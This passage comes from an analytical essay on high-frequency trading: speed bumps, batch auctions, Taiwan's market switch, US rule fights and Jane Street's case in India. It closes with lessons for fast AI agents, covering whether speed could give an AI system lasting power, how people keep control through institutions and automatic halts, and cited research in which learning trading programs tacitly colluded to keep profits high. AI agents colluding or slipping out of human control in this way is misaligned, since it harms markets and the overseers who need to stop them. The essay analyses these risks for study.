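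American rules required exchanges to respect each other's quotes only if those quotes were immediately available. When IEX applied to become an exchange, its rivals objected that its delayed quotes did not meet this requirement. The SEC approved IEX in June 2016 and decided that a delay of less than a millisecond was too short to matter.

Other exchanges proposed delaying only orders that would trade against a waiting quote, while letting cancellations through immediately. In the six-firm example, this would give the quote's owner time to cancel after every jump, which would eliminate both the prize and the spread.

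| Market | Delay | Orders delayed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, US shares | 350 microseconds | all incoming | SEC approved it in 2016 |
| NYSE American, US shares | 350 microseconds | all incoming | introduced in 2017, dropped in 2019 |
| TSX Alpha, Canadian shares | 1 to 3 milliseconds, at random | most orders that take a quote | introduced in 2015 |
| ICE Futures US, gold and silver | 3 milliseconds | orders that take a quote | CFTC allowed it in 2019 |
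| Cboe EDGA, US shares | 4 milliseconds | orders that take a quote | SEC rejected it in 2020 |

The SEC turned down Cboe's plan because the exchange had not shown that treating the two kinds of order differently was fair. The fear was that market makers would display attractive prices and withdraw them whenever somebody tried to trade.

Canada's experience suggests that this fear was reasonable. A fund that wants many shares usually buys on several exchanges at once. When part of its order reached the other exchanges, market makers on Alpha had a millisecond or more to see those trades and cancel their quotes before the rest arrived. Chen, Foley, Goldstein and Ruf found that Alpha's market makers benefited, but trading costs rose across the Canadian market. The delay protected market makers from ordinary investors making large purchases as well as from snipers.

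IEX got around the objection with an order type that the SEC approved in 2020. IEX's computer lowers or raises the price of a displayed order when a published formula predicts that the market is about to move. Citadel Securities sued to block the order type and lost in 2022. IEX has nonetheless remained small, with roughly 2% to 3% of American share trading for most of its history.

Kuhle proposes letting traders set the delay instead. An investor in Albany who buys in New York and Chicago can't make both orders arrive together, so a fast firm that sees the first can reach the other exchange before the second. If each order specified when the exchange should execute it, setting that time 150 milliseconds after sending would let more than 99% of such pairs execute together. This would help investors who split their orders, but it wouldn't stop firms from racing to trade on public news, which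 makes quotes stale on every exchange.

### Collecting orders into batches

Budish and colleagues proposed frequent batch auctions as a remedy along with their model of the race. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second or one second, without showing them to anyone. At the end it finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and everyone who trades in that auction gets that price. If there are too many orders at exactly that price, the exchange divides the available shares among them, regardless of when in the interval they arrived.

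Holding auctions at fixed intervals weakens the advantage of speed, partly because a quote's owner usually has time to cancel when news arrives. A firm that is 50 microseconds faster than the owner gains only if the news arrives in the last 50 microseconds before an auction. That happens for one news event in 2,000 if auctions are 100 milliseconds apart, and one in 20,000 if they are one second apart.

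Second, if the owner doesn't cancel in time, the snipers have to bid against each other. In the earlier example, where a unit on offer at $100.10 is suddenly worth $101.00, all five snipers' bids would arrive in the same batch. A firm that bids $100.50 loses to one that bids $100.60, and so on until the price is close to $101.00. The owner sells at that price and loses almost nothing.

Aldridge describes the total cost of batch auctions as U-shaped in the length of the interval between them, because short intervals leave some sniping and long ones leave prices out of date. No price can form between auctions, so news that arrives just after one isn't reflected in prices until the next, and an investor in a hurry waits half an interval on average. In Aldridge's own model, *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), this wait and the uncertainty about whether an order will execute make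 batch auctions the worst of three designs. In a simulation with 20,000 traders, a continuous public exchange produced 52% more total benefit than batch auctions.

The case for auctions depends on how much traders mind waiting, on average, half the interval between them. If auctions take place ten times a second, the average wait is 50 milliseconds, which a pension fund that spends the whole day buying a stock would hardly notice. Du and Zhu, whose work Aldridge also cites, calculate that when news comes at unpredictable times, a market should clear much more often than news arrives. Auctions may be able to do this without continuous trading. The jumps between Chicago and New York came about a thousand times a day, or once every 23 seconds of trading, so one auction a second would be 23 times as frequent.

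Jagannathan (2022), in *On Frequent Batch Auctions for Stocks*, replayed orders from a continuous market in one-second auctions and got nearly the same trades and prices. One-minute auctions made crashes considerably less severe. *From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015), however, concludes from a mathematical model that batching would make prices more stable only if markets cleared about once an hour. A replay can't settle the disagreement, because traders would send different orders if they knew they were bidding in an auction.

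### Taiwan changes its mind

Taiwan offers the best evidence from a real market. Until March 2020, its stock exchange, the fifteenth largest in the world by trading value, was the only one of the top 20 that relied mainly on batch auctions. Orders built up for about five seconds, the exchange cleared them at one price, and the next auction began immediately.

The exchange had already cut the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, in four steps between 2010 and 2014. Twu and Wang's *Call auction frequency and market quality* (2018) found that the market worked better overall after the cuts, though Aldridge points out that results were mixed on how well prices reflected information. Tseng found that institutional investors priced their orders more aggressively and split them into more pieces after the later cuts. So 25 seconds was probably too long, and few advocates of batching would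 dispute that.

Taiwan switched to continuous trading on March 23, 2020. Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, compared the 100 largest Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, whose market did not change. The switch came just as the pandemic hit, so in their main test they left out February to April and compared the three months before with the three months after.

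| Cost of a trade, in basis points | Under auctions | Under continuous trading | Change relative to Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to adverse selection | 4.66 | 8.43 | +36.4% |
| Everything else, including profit | 17.73 | 15.07 | −10.9% |
| Total (effective spread) | 22.38 | 23.50 | +5.1% |

Market makers lost much more to traders who knew or reacted sooner, as the theory of sniping predicts. By the adjusted estimate, continuous trading caused about 27% of adverse selection after the switch. This is close to the 31% of price impact that Aquilina and colleagues traced to races in London, although the two studies used very different methods and covered different countries.

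The increase in total cost is less certain. The adjusted rise of 36.4% in the first row is about 1.7 basis points and the fall of 10.9% in the second is about 1.9, which together would make trading slightly cheaper. The researchers' direct estimate of the total, though, is a rise of 1.1 basis points. They estimated each row separately, so the rows needn't add up exactly, but the result for adverse selection is clearly stronger.

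Company size made a big difference. Among the 100 companies, adverse selection rose most in the shares that traded most often. In the least traded third, savings elsewhere offset the increase, so the total cost of trading stayed the same. Lee, Riccò and Wang (2026) also studied smaller companies. According to Aldridge, they found that continuous trading made shares in medium-sized and small companies significantly easier to trade and their prices more accurate, and that those shares rose in value. For large companies, the effect on accuracy was marginal. Faster traders took more of the gains, while individual investors lost more in the smaller stocks.

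Aldridge concludes that batching delays prices most in thinly traded shares, where information is already scarce. That seems right for five-second intervals, but Budish and colleagues propose intervals of 0.1 to 1 second. Most races also take place in heavily traded shares, where Indriawan and colleagues found that batching had kept costs down. The results for small companies are a good argument against imposing one interval on every stock, but weaker evidence against half-second auctions in the largest companies' shares.

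Taiwan's tax on share sales also makes it an unusual place to study sniping. The tax is 0.3%, or half that for market makers, so a sniper needs a much larger price jump to profit there than in London or New York. A switch in either direction might have a larger effect in a market without the tax.

### Europe's borrowed prices

European exchanges run batch auctions alongside their continuous order books. These auctions grew mainly because of limits on "dark" trading, in which venues match orders without displaying them first, rather than because of speed. MiFID II capped dark trading, and in 2018 regulators began suspending it in shares that went over the cap. The auctions' share of trading on EU venues rose from about 0.5% in January 2018 to 2.4% in August, according to ESMA's *Final Report Call for Evidence on Periodic Auctions* (2019). The share fell back to about 1.7% after the first suspensions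 ended.

These auctions last about 100 milliseconds on average. Depending on the venue, an auction begins when an order arrives or when the system has found two orders that might match, rather than at set times. Traders told the regulator that they liked the auctions because they could trade at the mid price and had less to fear from high-frequency firms.

Aldridge reports that ESMA found 99.9% of the orders in these auctions were pegged to prices set elsewhere, and about 80% traded at the midpoint of the continuous market's spread. Price discovery can't happen in an auction where nearly every order takes its price from another market. In October 2019, ESMA (2019) followed up with an opinion on how these systems should set prices and what they must disclose.

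Advocates can reply that this describes a small auction next to a large continuous market. Traders in the auction use the continuous market's price because it is available. If the whole market ran on auctions, they would have to set their own prices, as they did in Taiwan for years. The reply seems correct to me, but it also means that we can learn little from Europe's auctions about whether a fully batched market would work well.

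Batch auctions' share of trading in European shares has kept growing, from 3.1% in 2022 to 6.2% in 2025, according to ESMA. Virtu's *EU Market Structure Monthly* (2026) reports a 13% share for April 2026, but its breakdown has no category for trades investment firms make directly with their clients. Some of the growth still comes from features other than batching. Each of these auction systems makes at least 40% of its trades at prices between ticks, which the continuous books don't normally allow. When regulators suspended dark trading in 355 instruments in October 2025, auction trading in them rose again.

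Some evidence suggests that frequent batch auctions protect the people who use them. *Frequent Batch Auctions under Liquidity Constraints* (Zhang and Ibikunle, 2021) linked the auctions to lower adverse selection costs, although the benefit was too small to offset the harm done by the limits on dark trading.

### Why so little changed

No major exchange has replaced its continuous order book with frequent batch auctions, as *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes. Exchanges would lose income from selling speed, and probably trading fees too. Indriawan and colleagues found that volume rose after Taiwan switched from batch auctions to continuous trading. They think sniping caused the increase, since every successful snipe is also a trade. Cboe won permission in 2021 to run batch auctions on one of its smaller American exchanges, but kept the continuous book running beside them.

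Trading firms have also argued against frequent batch auctions. In *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), Citadel Securities warns that batching could reduce volumes and widen spreads, using Taiwan as its test case. The firm has an obvious interest in the outcome, but the results for smaller Taiwanese companies give its argument some support.

American regulators mostly failed when they tried to impose rules on the firms themselves. In 2015 the CFTC proposed requiring fast futures traders to register and to let officials inspect their source code. Firms objected that the code was their most valuable secret, and the agency withdrew the plan in 2020.

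In February 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have made many high-frequency firms and some funds that regularly supplied quotes to the market register as dealers, meet capital requirements and report more. The industry sued, and in November 2024 a federal court in Texas struck the rule down, holding that it erased the line Congress had drawn between a dealer and someone who trades for himself. The SEC dropped its appeal in early 2025. The rule would have raised these firms' costs without changing who won a race.

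The SEC also proposed the Order Competition Rule in 2022, which would have sent many small investors' orders into brief auctions before a market maker could fill them. The auctions would have brought price competition to the business that non-bank firms had built outside the exchanges. The SEC withdrew the rule and thirteen other proposals in June 2025.

### The trade-through rule

On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, the trade-through rule, which stops an exchange from executing a trade at a worse price than the best one displayed on another exchange. The proposal would also rescind Rule 610(e), which requires exchanges to discourage their members from displaying a bid equal to or above another exchange's ask. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026), calls the proposal the most substantial reconsideration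 of Regulation NMS since 2005.

SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the trade-through rule "a grave misstep", according to Law360's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*. Comments on the proposal to rescind it closed on August 17. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official said the rule will likely end in the first quarter of 2027.

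Citadel Securities opposes the plan. In a letter to the SEC, described in CFi.CN's *华尔街巨头Citadel反对SEC废除股票最佳执行规则* (2026), the firm estimates the savings at only about $250,000 a day and warns that brokers would send more small investors' orders away from the exchanges, giving traders less reason to post good prices in public. It suggests protecting an exchange's quotes only if the exchange handles a minimum share of trading. Citadel Securities fills a large share of those small orders itself, so it might be expected to gain from the change.

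Ending the order protection rule could raise or lower the value of speed. Brokers now have to pay attention to every exchange with a protected quote, however small, and a price change on one can leave stale quotes on all the others. Without the rule, brokers could ignore the smallest exchanges, and some of those might close, leaving fewer places to race and fewer connections to buy. An exchange could also try a longer delay or a batch auction without losing a legal protection that its rivals kept.

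But if Rule 610(e) is also removed, one exchange's bid may more often exceed another's ask. Only the first trader to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one would make an immediate profit. More trading off the exchanges would shrink the race but favour firms that already have arrangements with brokers.

### China's limits

China has acted more directly against fast trading. Its rules on programme trading, the official term for automated trading, took effect in October 2024 and require traders to report their accounts and strategies before they start. Detailed exchange rules followed in July 2025. An account counts as high-frequency if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second or 20,000 in a day, and exchanges can then charge it higher fees and watch it more closely. The daily threshold averages only about 1.4 a second over a four-hour trading day, so it catches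 many traders who never come near 300 in one second.

Speed was already worth less in Chinese shares than in American ones, because investors in China generally can't sell a share until the day after they buy it. Futures don't have this restriction. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that futures exchanges in Shanghai and Guangzhou had told brokers to move their clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centres.

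Ending co-location removes an advantage that firms could buy, and may narrow the gap between those that bought it and everyone else. But exchanges still process messages one at a time, so firms still gain by arriving first and have a reason to look for the nearest building outside. Each kilometre closer would save about five microseconds over ordinary fibre.

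## What the firms gained besides profit

Trading profits can disappear, as they did for many HFT firms after 2009. If speed also brought lasting power, we would expect to find that people never regained the work they lost to machines, that firms kept their rank, that markets can't easily do without those firms, and that the rules suit them. The evidence is strong for the first and mixed for the rest.

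### The trading floor

In 1990 and 1991, brokers and specialists on the NYSE floor handled about 70% of the exchange's volume. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2007) shows how quickly that share fell.

| Period | Floor traders' share of NYSE volume |
|---|---|
| 1990–91 | 70% |
| 1997 | 55% |
| June 2006 | slightly over 20% |
| Month before a stock's switch to automated trading, 2006–07 | 15% |
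| Month after the switch | 11% |
| Mid-2007 | under 10% |

The figures around the switch come from a sample of 500 stocks, so they don't exactly match the earlier ones. But most of the decline clearly came before the NYSE offered fully automated access, and years before firms competed over microseconds. The decline was under way in the 1990s and sped up from around January 2002, when the exchange started letting traders elsewhere see its limit order book. Many of the electronic orders also came from ordinary investors and their brokers, so HFT firms account for only part of the displacement.

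After the switch, orders executed faster, but spreads and short-lived price swings increased relative to those of similar NASDAQ stocks. Hendershott and Moulton suggest that floor traders had cooperated because they met every day and could punish anyone who took advantage of them. Automating the NYSE's quotes in 2003 had narrowed spreads for large companies, so that change seems to have helped investors more than removing the floor traders did.

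The NYSE kept a floor, unlike London, whose floor closed two weeks after the exchange went electronic in 1986, according to Markets Media. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) describe a design that confines manual trading to the open, the close and crises. They credit this design for the NYSE having no trades to cancel after the flash crash of May 2010, while exchanges without floors had to cancel more than 15,000. This supports keeping people on the floor, but the NYSE also slowed its automated trading when prices moved too fast, which may have sent some of the damaging orders to other exchanges.

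None of this reversed the displacement. When the pandemic closed the NYSE floor in March 2020, trading continued electronically. *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, from SIFMA, the American securities industry's trade association, estimated that people were involved in only 1% to 2% of share volume by then. The specialist's job still exists, now called designated market maker, but automated firms such as Citadel Securities and GTS do most of it.

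### The leaders of 2009

Most HFT firms were private, and there was no reliable ranking of them in 2009. The table tracks twelve well-known firms from around that time. Getco was prominent enough that its chief executive sat on the panel at a 2010 SEC roundtable.

| Firm | What happened | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Getco, Knight Capital | merged in 2013; Virtu bought the result in 2017 | part of Virtu |
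| Madison Tyler | merged with Virtu in 2011 | part of Virtu |
| Chopper Trading, RGM Advisors | DRW bought Chopper's assets in 2015 and RGM later | part of DRW |
| Sun Trading | Hudson River Trading bought it in 2018 | part of Hudson River |
| Virtu | grew by buying rivals | independent, but far behind the largest firms |
| DRW, Jump Trading | stayed private | independent |
| Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading | expanded into slower trading and new markets | among the three largest by reported revenue |
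| Jane Street | grew from hard-to-price funds, not from speed | the largest |

Half of the twelve no longer exist as separate firms, but that proportion means little because the list leaves out small firms that closed and probably favours names that people still remember. The order at the top is more informative. Getco, one of the fastest and best-known firms of 2009, lost its independence within eight years, while the present leader became known for pricing funds well. Two early leaders, Citadel Securities and Hudson River, stayed near the top by adding other businesses.

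### How much depends on a few firms

The concentration is greatest in small investors' trades. When the SEC proposed its Order Competition Rule in 2022, it reported that brokers sent more than 90% of these investors' immediately tradable share orders to six firms, called wholesalers. Two of them, Citadel Securities and Virtu, handled about two-thirds of the wholesalers' volume. Citadel Securities has said that it handles roughly a quarter of all trading in American shares. Jane Street accounted for about a tenth of North American share trading in 2023 and is one of the main dealers in exchange-traded funds.

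If a wholesaler with a third of the business stopped overnight, the others would have to handle 50% more and would probably widen their spreads until they had adjusted. Something close to this happened in August 2012. Knight handled roughly a sixth of American share trading, and on the day its software failed, it told customers to send their orders elsewhere. They did, and the market kept working. A firm can therefore be very large and still be replaceable, at least if its rivals are healthy.

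The danger is greater when many firms retreat at once. In a 2015 report on the Treasury bond event of October 2014, the Federal Reserve and other American authorities found that fast trading firms accounted for more than half of trading in Treasury futures and in the electronic market between dealers. The firms kept trading that day but offered much smaller quantities. They pulled back again in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve bought roughly $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks. Their retreat explains only part of that rescue, because the main problem was heavy selling by funds and foreign governments.

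This kind of dependence gives the firms some protection as a group, because a regulator has to consider who would quote prices if they all left, but it protects any single firm much less.

### Exchanges, lobbying and lawsuits

Trading firms have also tried to shape the markets they trade in. In 2005 the founder of the HFT firm Tradebot started an exchange, BATS, and Getco invested in it. Citadel Securities and Virtu were among the nine founders of Members Exchange, which opened in 2020 promising lower fees. Owning part of an exchange gives a firm some leverage over what it pays for data and connections, but it doesn't give the firm faster access than other traders can get.

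The firms do much of their lobbying in public letters. Hudson River Trading (2010) wrote to the SEC about topics including co-location, direct data feeds and batch processing, and asked it to judge any change by the effect on long-term market efficiency and on investors. It also joined three other trading firms in a separate letter. The main American disputes since then have had mixed results.

| Dispute | What the industry did | Result |
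|---|---|---|
| IEX's application to become an exchange | Citadel Securities and others opposed it | lost, 2016 |
| Official access to source code | trading firms objected | won: CFTC withdrew the plan, 2020 |
| IEX's protective order type | Citadel Securities sued the SEC | lost, 2022 |
| Registration of fast firms as dealers | fund associations sued the SEC | won, 2024 |
| Auctions for small investors' orders | wholesalers opposed them | won: SEC withdrew the plan, 2025 |
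| Who pays for a database of all American orders | Citadel Securities and a trade group sued the SEC | won, 2025 |

The industry has done better at stopping new duties than at stopping a competitor's new product. It is hard to tell how much its arguments mattered, because the SEC's withdrawals in 2025 came under new leadership that dropped many other rules at the same time. The firms also don't always want the same thing, since a wholesaler that earns its money from brokers' orders has different interests from a firm that races on exchanges.

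### Jane Street in India

Winning cases in Washington didn't help Jane Street with India's regulator. On July 3, 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) barred four of the firm's companies from the country's securities markets and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $570 million), which it called unlawful gains. SEBI issued this interim order before hearing the firm's defence and left the final decision for later.

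In 2024 Jane Street sued a hedge fund, Millennium Management, over a secret trading strategy, and the case revealed that Jane Street had made $1 billion trading Indian options, according to Vishnoi, Hu and Chakraborty (2025), in *Jane Street curbed in India after $4.3 billion trading gain*. SEBI read the news reports and began examining the trades.

The full order, published by the National Stock Exchange of India as *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), mostly concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 bank shares. Options on the index expired every week, and on those days the options market was far larger than the market in the shares. On January 17, 2024, SEBI's main example, options turnover was equivalent to 353 times the turnover in the 12 shares. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, while only 4,675 traded all three of the biggest bank shares.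 Someone who could move prices in the smaller share market could therefore profit in the options market.

| January 17, 2024 | Bank shares and their futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Jane Street buys 43.7 billion rupees' worth | it builds a bet on a fall equivalent to 321 billion rupees |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | it sells nearly all of them, at a loss | it closes part of the bet and lets the rest expire at a profit |

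SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, which made it cheaper to bet on a fall, and that the afternoon sales then helped push the index down. This would be profitable because the options position was much larger than the share position. A 1% fall would cost about 0.4 billion rupees on the shares and earn about 3.2 billion on the options. Jane Street made 7.3 billion rupees on Bank Nifty options that day.

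SEBI found the same pattern on 15 days. It alleges that on six other days the firm traded heavily near the close to move the index level that determined the value of its options. Three of those six days were in May 2025, after the National Stock Exchange had warned the firm in February to avoid such trading.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Business Standard reported that in a letter to staff, the firm called its trades "basic index arbitrage" and said SEBI had repeatedly rebuffed its attempts to talk. Arbitrage would explain buying shares and selling the index through options when the two prices were out of line. But the two sides of an arbitrage should be about the same size, and the options bet was more than seven times as large as the share purchases, so arbitrage alone doesn't account for the position. The firm may simply have expected the index to fall, which is legal. The index had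 opened 3% lower that morning after a large bank's disappointing results.

SEBI's evidence has weaknesses too. It measured Jane Street's effect on prices by adding up how far each of the firm's trades was above or below the trade before. By this measure, the firm's purchases of one bank's shares, which cost about 990 rupees each, pushed the price up by 1,653 rupees, while everyone else pushed it down by 1,659. The method counts every small move even if the price reverses a moment later, so it shows that the firm was buying aggressively, but not where the price would have been without the firm's trades. SEBI also began its search with the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, and selecting days by profit tends to make a trader's bets look suspiciously good.

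Jane Street made a trading profit of 365 billion rupees ($4.3 billion) in India from January 2023 to March 2025. The alleged unlawful gains equal about 13% of that. SEBI itself says that large profits are not a sign of illegality.

Jane Street deposited the money on July 14, 2025, and SEBI lifted the trading ban a week later (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The exchanges still have to watch its trading closely. In September 2026 the firm told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that two earlier reviews, by the exchange and by SEBI's surveillance department, had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reviews covered trading only up to April 2024. In October its lawyer argued that the bank shares had sometimes risen while the firm was selling. The firm had still not resumed trading in India (Deccan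 Chronicle, 2026, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*).

In its appeal, Jane Street is seeking full order records, including the names of those on the other side of its trades. SEBI says the names are irrelevant because it hasn't alleged collusion. On October 21, 2026, the tribunal finished hearing both sides and put off its ruling, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI told the tribunal it was still investigating, so nobody has yet decided whether the firm manipulated the market.

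One regulator thus shut Jane Street, the world's most profitable trading firm, out of a market that had supplied more than a tenth of its revenue, and did so before proving any wrongdoing. Jane Street's revenue for 2025 was still a record because it traded many other things in many other places. A firm with a single fast strategy in one country would probably not have survived.

### Effects on other companies

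If fast trading changes what it costs a company to raise money, its influence extends well beyond trading. Investors pay more for shares that cost less to resell, and a company with a higher share price can sell a smaller stake to raise the same amount. To raise $100 million, it must sell five million shares at $20 each, but only about 4.76 million at $21.

Hendershott and Moulton cite a study by Easley, Hendershott and Ramadorai of an earlier NYSE upgrade that reduced the floor traders' speed advantage over everyone else. Shares became easier to trade and their prices rose. The benefit came from narrowing a gap in speed, so the finding supports giving everybody faster access rather than letting a few firms get further ahead.

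There is also evidence of harm. An investor who spends months researching a company has to trade to profit from the work, and fast programs can detect those trades and move the price first, which makes research less profitable. Brian Weller, in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (2018), found that share prices contained less information ahead of company announcements where algorithms were more active, by 9% to 13% for each standard deviation of algorithmic activity. Share prices would then be a worse guide for managers and lenders who use them to make investment decisions. Weller's measure covers algorithms of all kinds, not only HFT.

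The finance professor Gbenga Ibikunle concludes in *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (International Banker, 2026) that HFT affects companies' financing costs and investment, but not all companies in the same way. Taiwan's experience fits this, since smaller companies' shares gained most from the switch to continuous trading. The evidence is good enough to say that the effects exist, but not to say whether companies as a whole have gained or lost.

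### Why machines are safer than firms

When an automated firm has failed or sold out, other automated firms have usually taken over its business. Knight's customers sent their orders to its rivals within hours, and Virtu, DRW and Hudson River absorbed half the firms in the table above. SEBI's ban applied only to Jane Street's companies, so other algorithmic traders could continue. Algorithmic traders made about $7 billion in gross profits from Indian derivatives in the year to March 2024, according to Vishnoi and colleagues.

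A trading firm needs exchanges to connect it, brokers to send it orders and regulators to let it trade, but all of them can replace it with a competitor. They can't easily go back to human dealers, who could not keep thousands of linked prices up to date. Computers would send the orders even in frequent batch auctions.

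## What carries over to AI systems that act faster than people

Several writers on AI have drawn lessons from high-frequency trading. Most of them discuss the flash crash of May 2010 rather than who made money, so their comparisons are more useful for understanding accidents than power.

### What writers have taken from the comparison

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) draws three lessons from the crash. Simple programs can interact in ways nobody expects. A sensible instruction can do great harm when the assumption behind it fails, as when the mutual fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more selling. And when events move too fast for people, safeguards have to be automatic and already in place, like the exchange's five-second pause. But Bostrom calls the episode a digression. The trading programs weren't especially intelligent, and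 the book is mainly about a fundamentally different kind of threat.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, treat the crash as a feedback loop in which each program's trades change the conditions the others react to. Competition pushes firms to use programs that act faster than the people supervising them. Hammond and colleagues therefore expect more instability where there are many fast AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. If a handful of AI models made the decisions for a vast number of agents, agents that looked independent might all react the same way at once. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most of the research behind these worries uses simple learning programs in small, abstract games.

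*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) imagines markets in which AI agents trade with each other on people's behalf, and warns that a flash crash there could spill over into the ordinary economy. It says that automated programs triggered the 2010 flash crash, but the evidence it cites, from Kirilenko and colleagues, doesn't support a claim that strong.

They also suggest that personal assistants might bargain for their users at great speed, which they call high-frequency negotiation, and that people with weaker assistants could lose out. The study they cite found that more capable assistants got better deals, which is evidence about skill rather than speed. Speed would matter if two assistants wanted the same hotel room and the hotel gave it to whoever asked first, but not if the hotel waited an hour and took the better offer.

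Aldridge points out that AI agents have common standards for using tools, paying and identifying themselves, but none for deciding who gets something that many of them want. She concludes from her survey that whoever controls the queue takes the profit. The Ethereum blockchain, for example, processes transactions in batches every 12 seconds, and a "block builder" chooses their order. The builder can buy just before a customer's order raises the price and sell just after it, without having to be faster than other traders.

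Financial authorities mostly worry about crises. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI agents could amplify market swings if they responded to the same trigger in similar ways. She said that, for now, trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at the same danger in November, according to *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026).

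The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) expects that crises that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours, leaving almost no time to intervene. It also expects AI to make ordinary days calmer and extreme moves more likely. If so, a long quiet spell would be poor evidence of safety. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), however, think AI puts new pressure on existing weaknesses but doesn't fundamentally threaten financial stability. Speed is one of their four concerns. Their view fits the history of flash crashes, which had many different triggers and don't seem to have become more common as machines took over trading.

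*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the new element is fast feedback outside high-frequency trading. If one shop cut a price slightly, many shopping agents might switch to it at once, and the shop's response would then be a signal to all of them.

### An argument that speed brings little power

The record of trading firms also suggests an argument about power, which has four premises:

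- Speed pays by rank, so a firm gains only while it is ahead of its rivals.
- Rivals copy the technology, so no lead lasts long.
- Each opportunity is small, so winning many of them doesn't add up to control of anything larger.
- Other people control the rules and the connections, and can change them or cut a firm off.

If all four also hold for an AI system that carries out ordinary human plans very quickly, its owner might make a lot of money but would gain little lasting power.

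Exchanges reward traders for being faster than their rivals because a stale quote goes to whoever reaches it first. Few other institutions work this way. Governments usually compare contract bids after a deadline, and elections take place on a fixed day however early a campaign has its speeches ready. In software, absolute speed is useful, since a company that writes a program in a day instead of a month can use it weeks sooner, whatever its rivals do. But its power over rivals still depends on how much faster it is than they are, and that lead shrinks if they speed up too.

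Computer security is closer to sniping. Breeden warns that attackers can study a software fix to find the flaw it repairs, then use that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. An unrepaired computer is like a stale quote, because its owner has to act before any of the attackers does. But the prize can be a whole company's records rather than a few hundred shares. The race may also last hours or days, so a lead of microseconds doesn't matter, but a machine can still act much sooner than a busy person.

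Breeden says that open models, which anyone can download, may trail the most advanced closed ones by only four to eight months. Trading firms that used microwave links between Chicago and New York stayed ahead as a group for about two years, so AI developers seem to lose a lead to copying faster.

But the leaders are improving too. The length of the software tasks that the newest models could complete doubled roughly every seven months in 2019 and every four months in 2024, according to figures Breeden cites. At the 2024 rate, a model four months ahead could handle tasks twice as long as its follower could, and a model eight months ahead could handle tasks four times as long. These figures measure how much work a model can do alone, though, rather than how quickly it finishes. Trading firms had little left to gain once they approached the speed of light, and AI developers face no known limit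 as close as that.

Copying also may not eliminate the profit. Aldridge describes work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji in which trading programs that learned by trial and error kept their profits above the competitive level without communicating or being told to collude. In one version, each program avoided competing harder because the others would punish it for doing so. In the other, they had all learned the same mistake. So a group of equally fast AI systems could keep a gain that none of them could keep alone.

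The average race over a stale quote in London's largest shares was worth about £2, and the quote limited how much anyone could win. Ordinary plans have no such limit, but they include slow steps. The computer scientist Wilks (2019) notes that very fast trading programs made fortunes, while a superfast teacher or diplomat would probably not do very well.

The invented examples in the table show why. Each plan takes people 100 days, and a machine does its share of the work 100 times as fast.

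| Plan | Work the machine can do | Waiting for people and events | New total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 95 days | 5 days | 6 days | 17 times |
| Opening a business | 60 days | 40 days | 40.6 days | 2.5 times |
| Passing a law | 20 days | 80 days | 80.2 days | 1.25 times |

Even an infinitely fast machine would need 80 days to pass the law, but it could work on a thousand other plans while it waited. High-frequency traders also made their money from huge numbers of small gains. But there are only so many customers for new businesses and votes for new laws.

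**Control.** An AI system that runs a business depends on banks, courts, suppliers and whoever operates its computers, as a trading firm depends on exchanges and brokers. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) argues that the effects of AI agents come less from a model's ability than from how institutions and infrastructure connect it to the world. This supports the premise, since people choose most of those connections.

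People also have to use their control in time. Breeden doubts that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does. Even people with time to step in may not. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The system's operators had a minute to overrule it but decided to trust it.

Several proposals therefore borrow automatic limits from markets. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests starting with higher transaction costs or a cap on requests from unusually active agents, and escalating to a halt to all non-essential activity until the cause of the problem is found. Hammond and colleagues add that regulators could return agents to earlier strategies or stagger their updates. An exchange can enforce a halt because every order passes through its computers. Agents that write code,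 send e-mails and buy things across thousands of services have no single gateway, so a general halt would be much harder to enforce.

The company that supplies the agents might also run the place where they trade, which would give it the exchange's lasting position as well as the trader's. Breeden mentions the risk of "walled gardens" as AI firms and payment systems each develop their own rules for how agents deal with merchants.

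### Where the comparison may fail

One objection is that high-frequency trading sped up only reactions. A rule for winning a race fits on a single chip, and applying it faster doesn't produce a better rule. An AI system might also speed up planning, learning and research, including research on AI, and use each gain to get the next one sooner.

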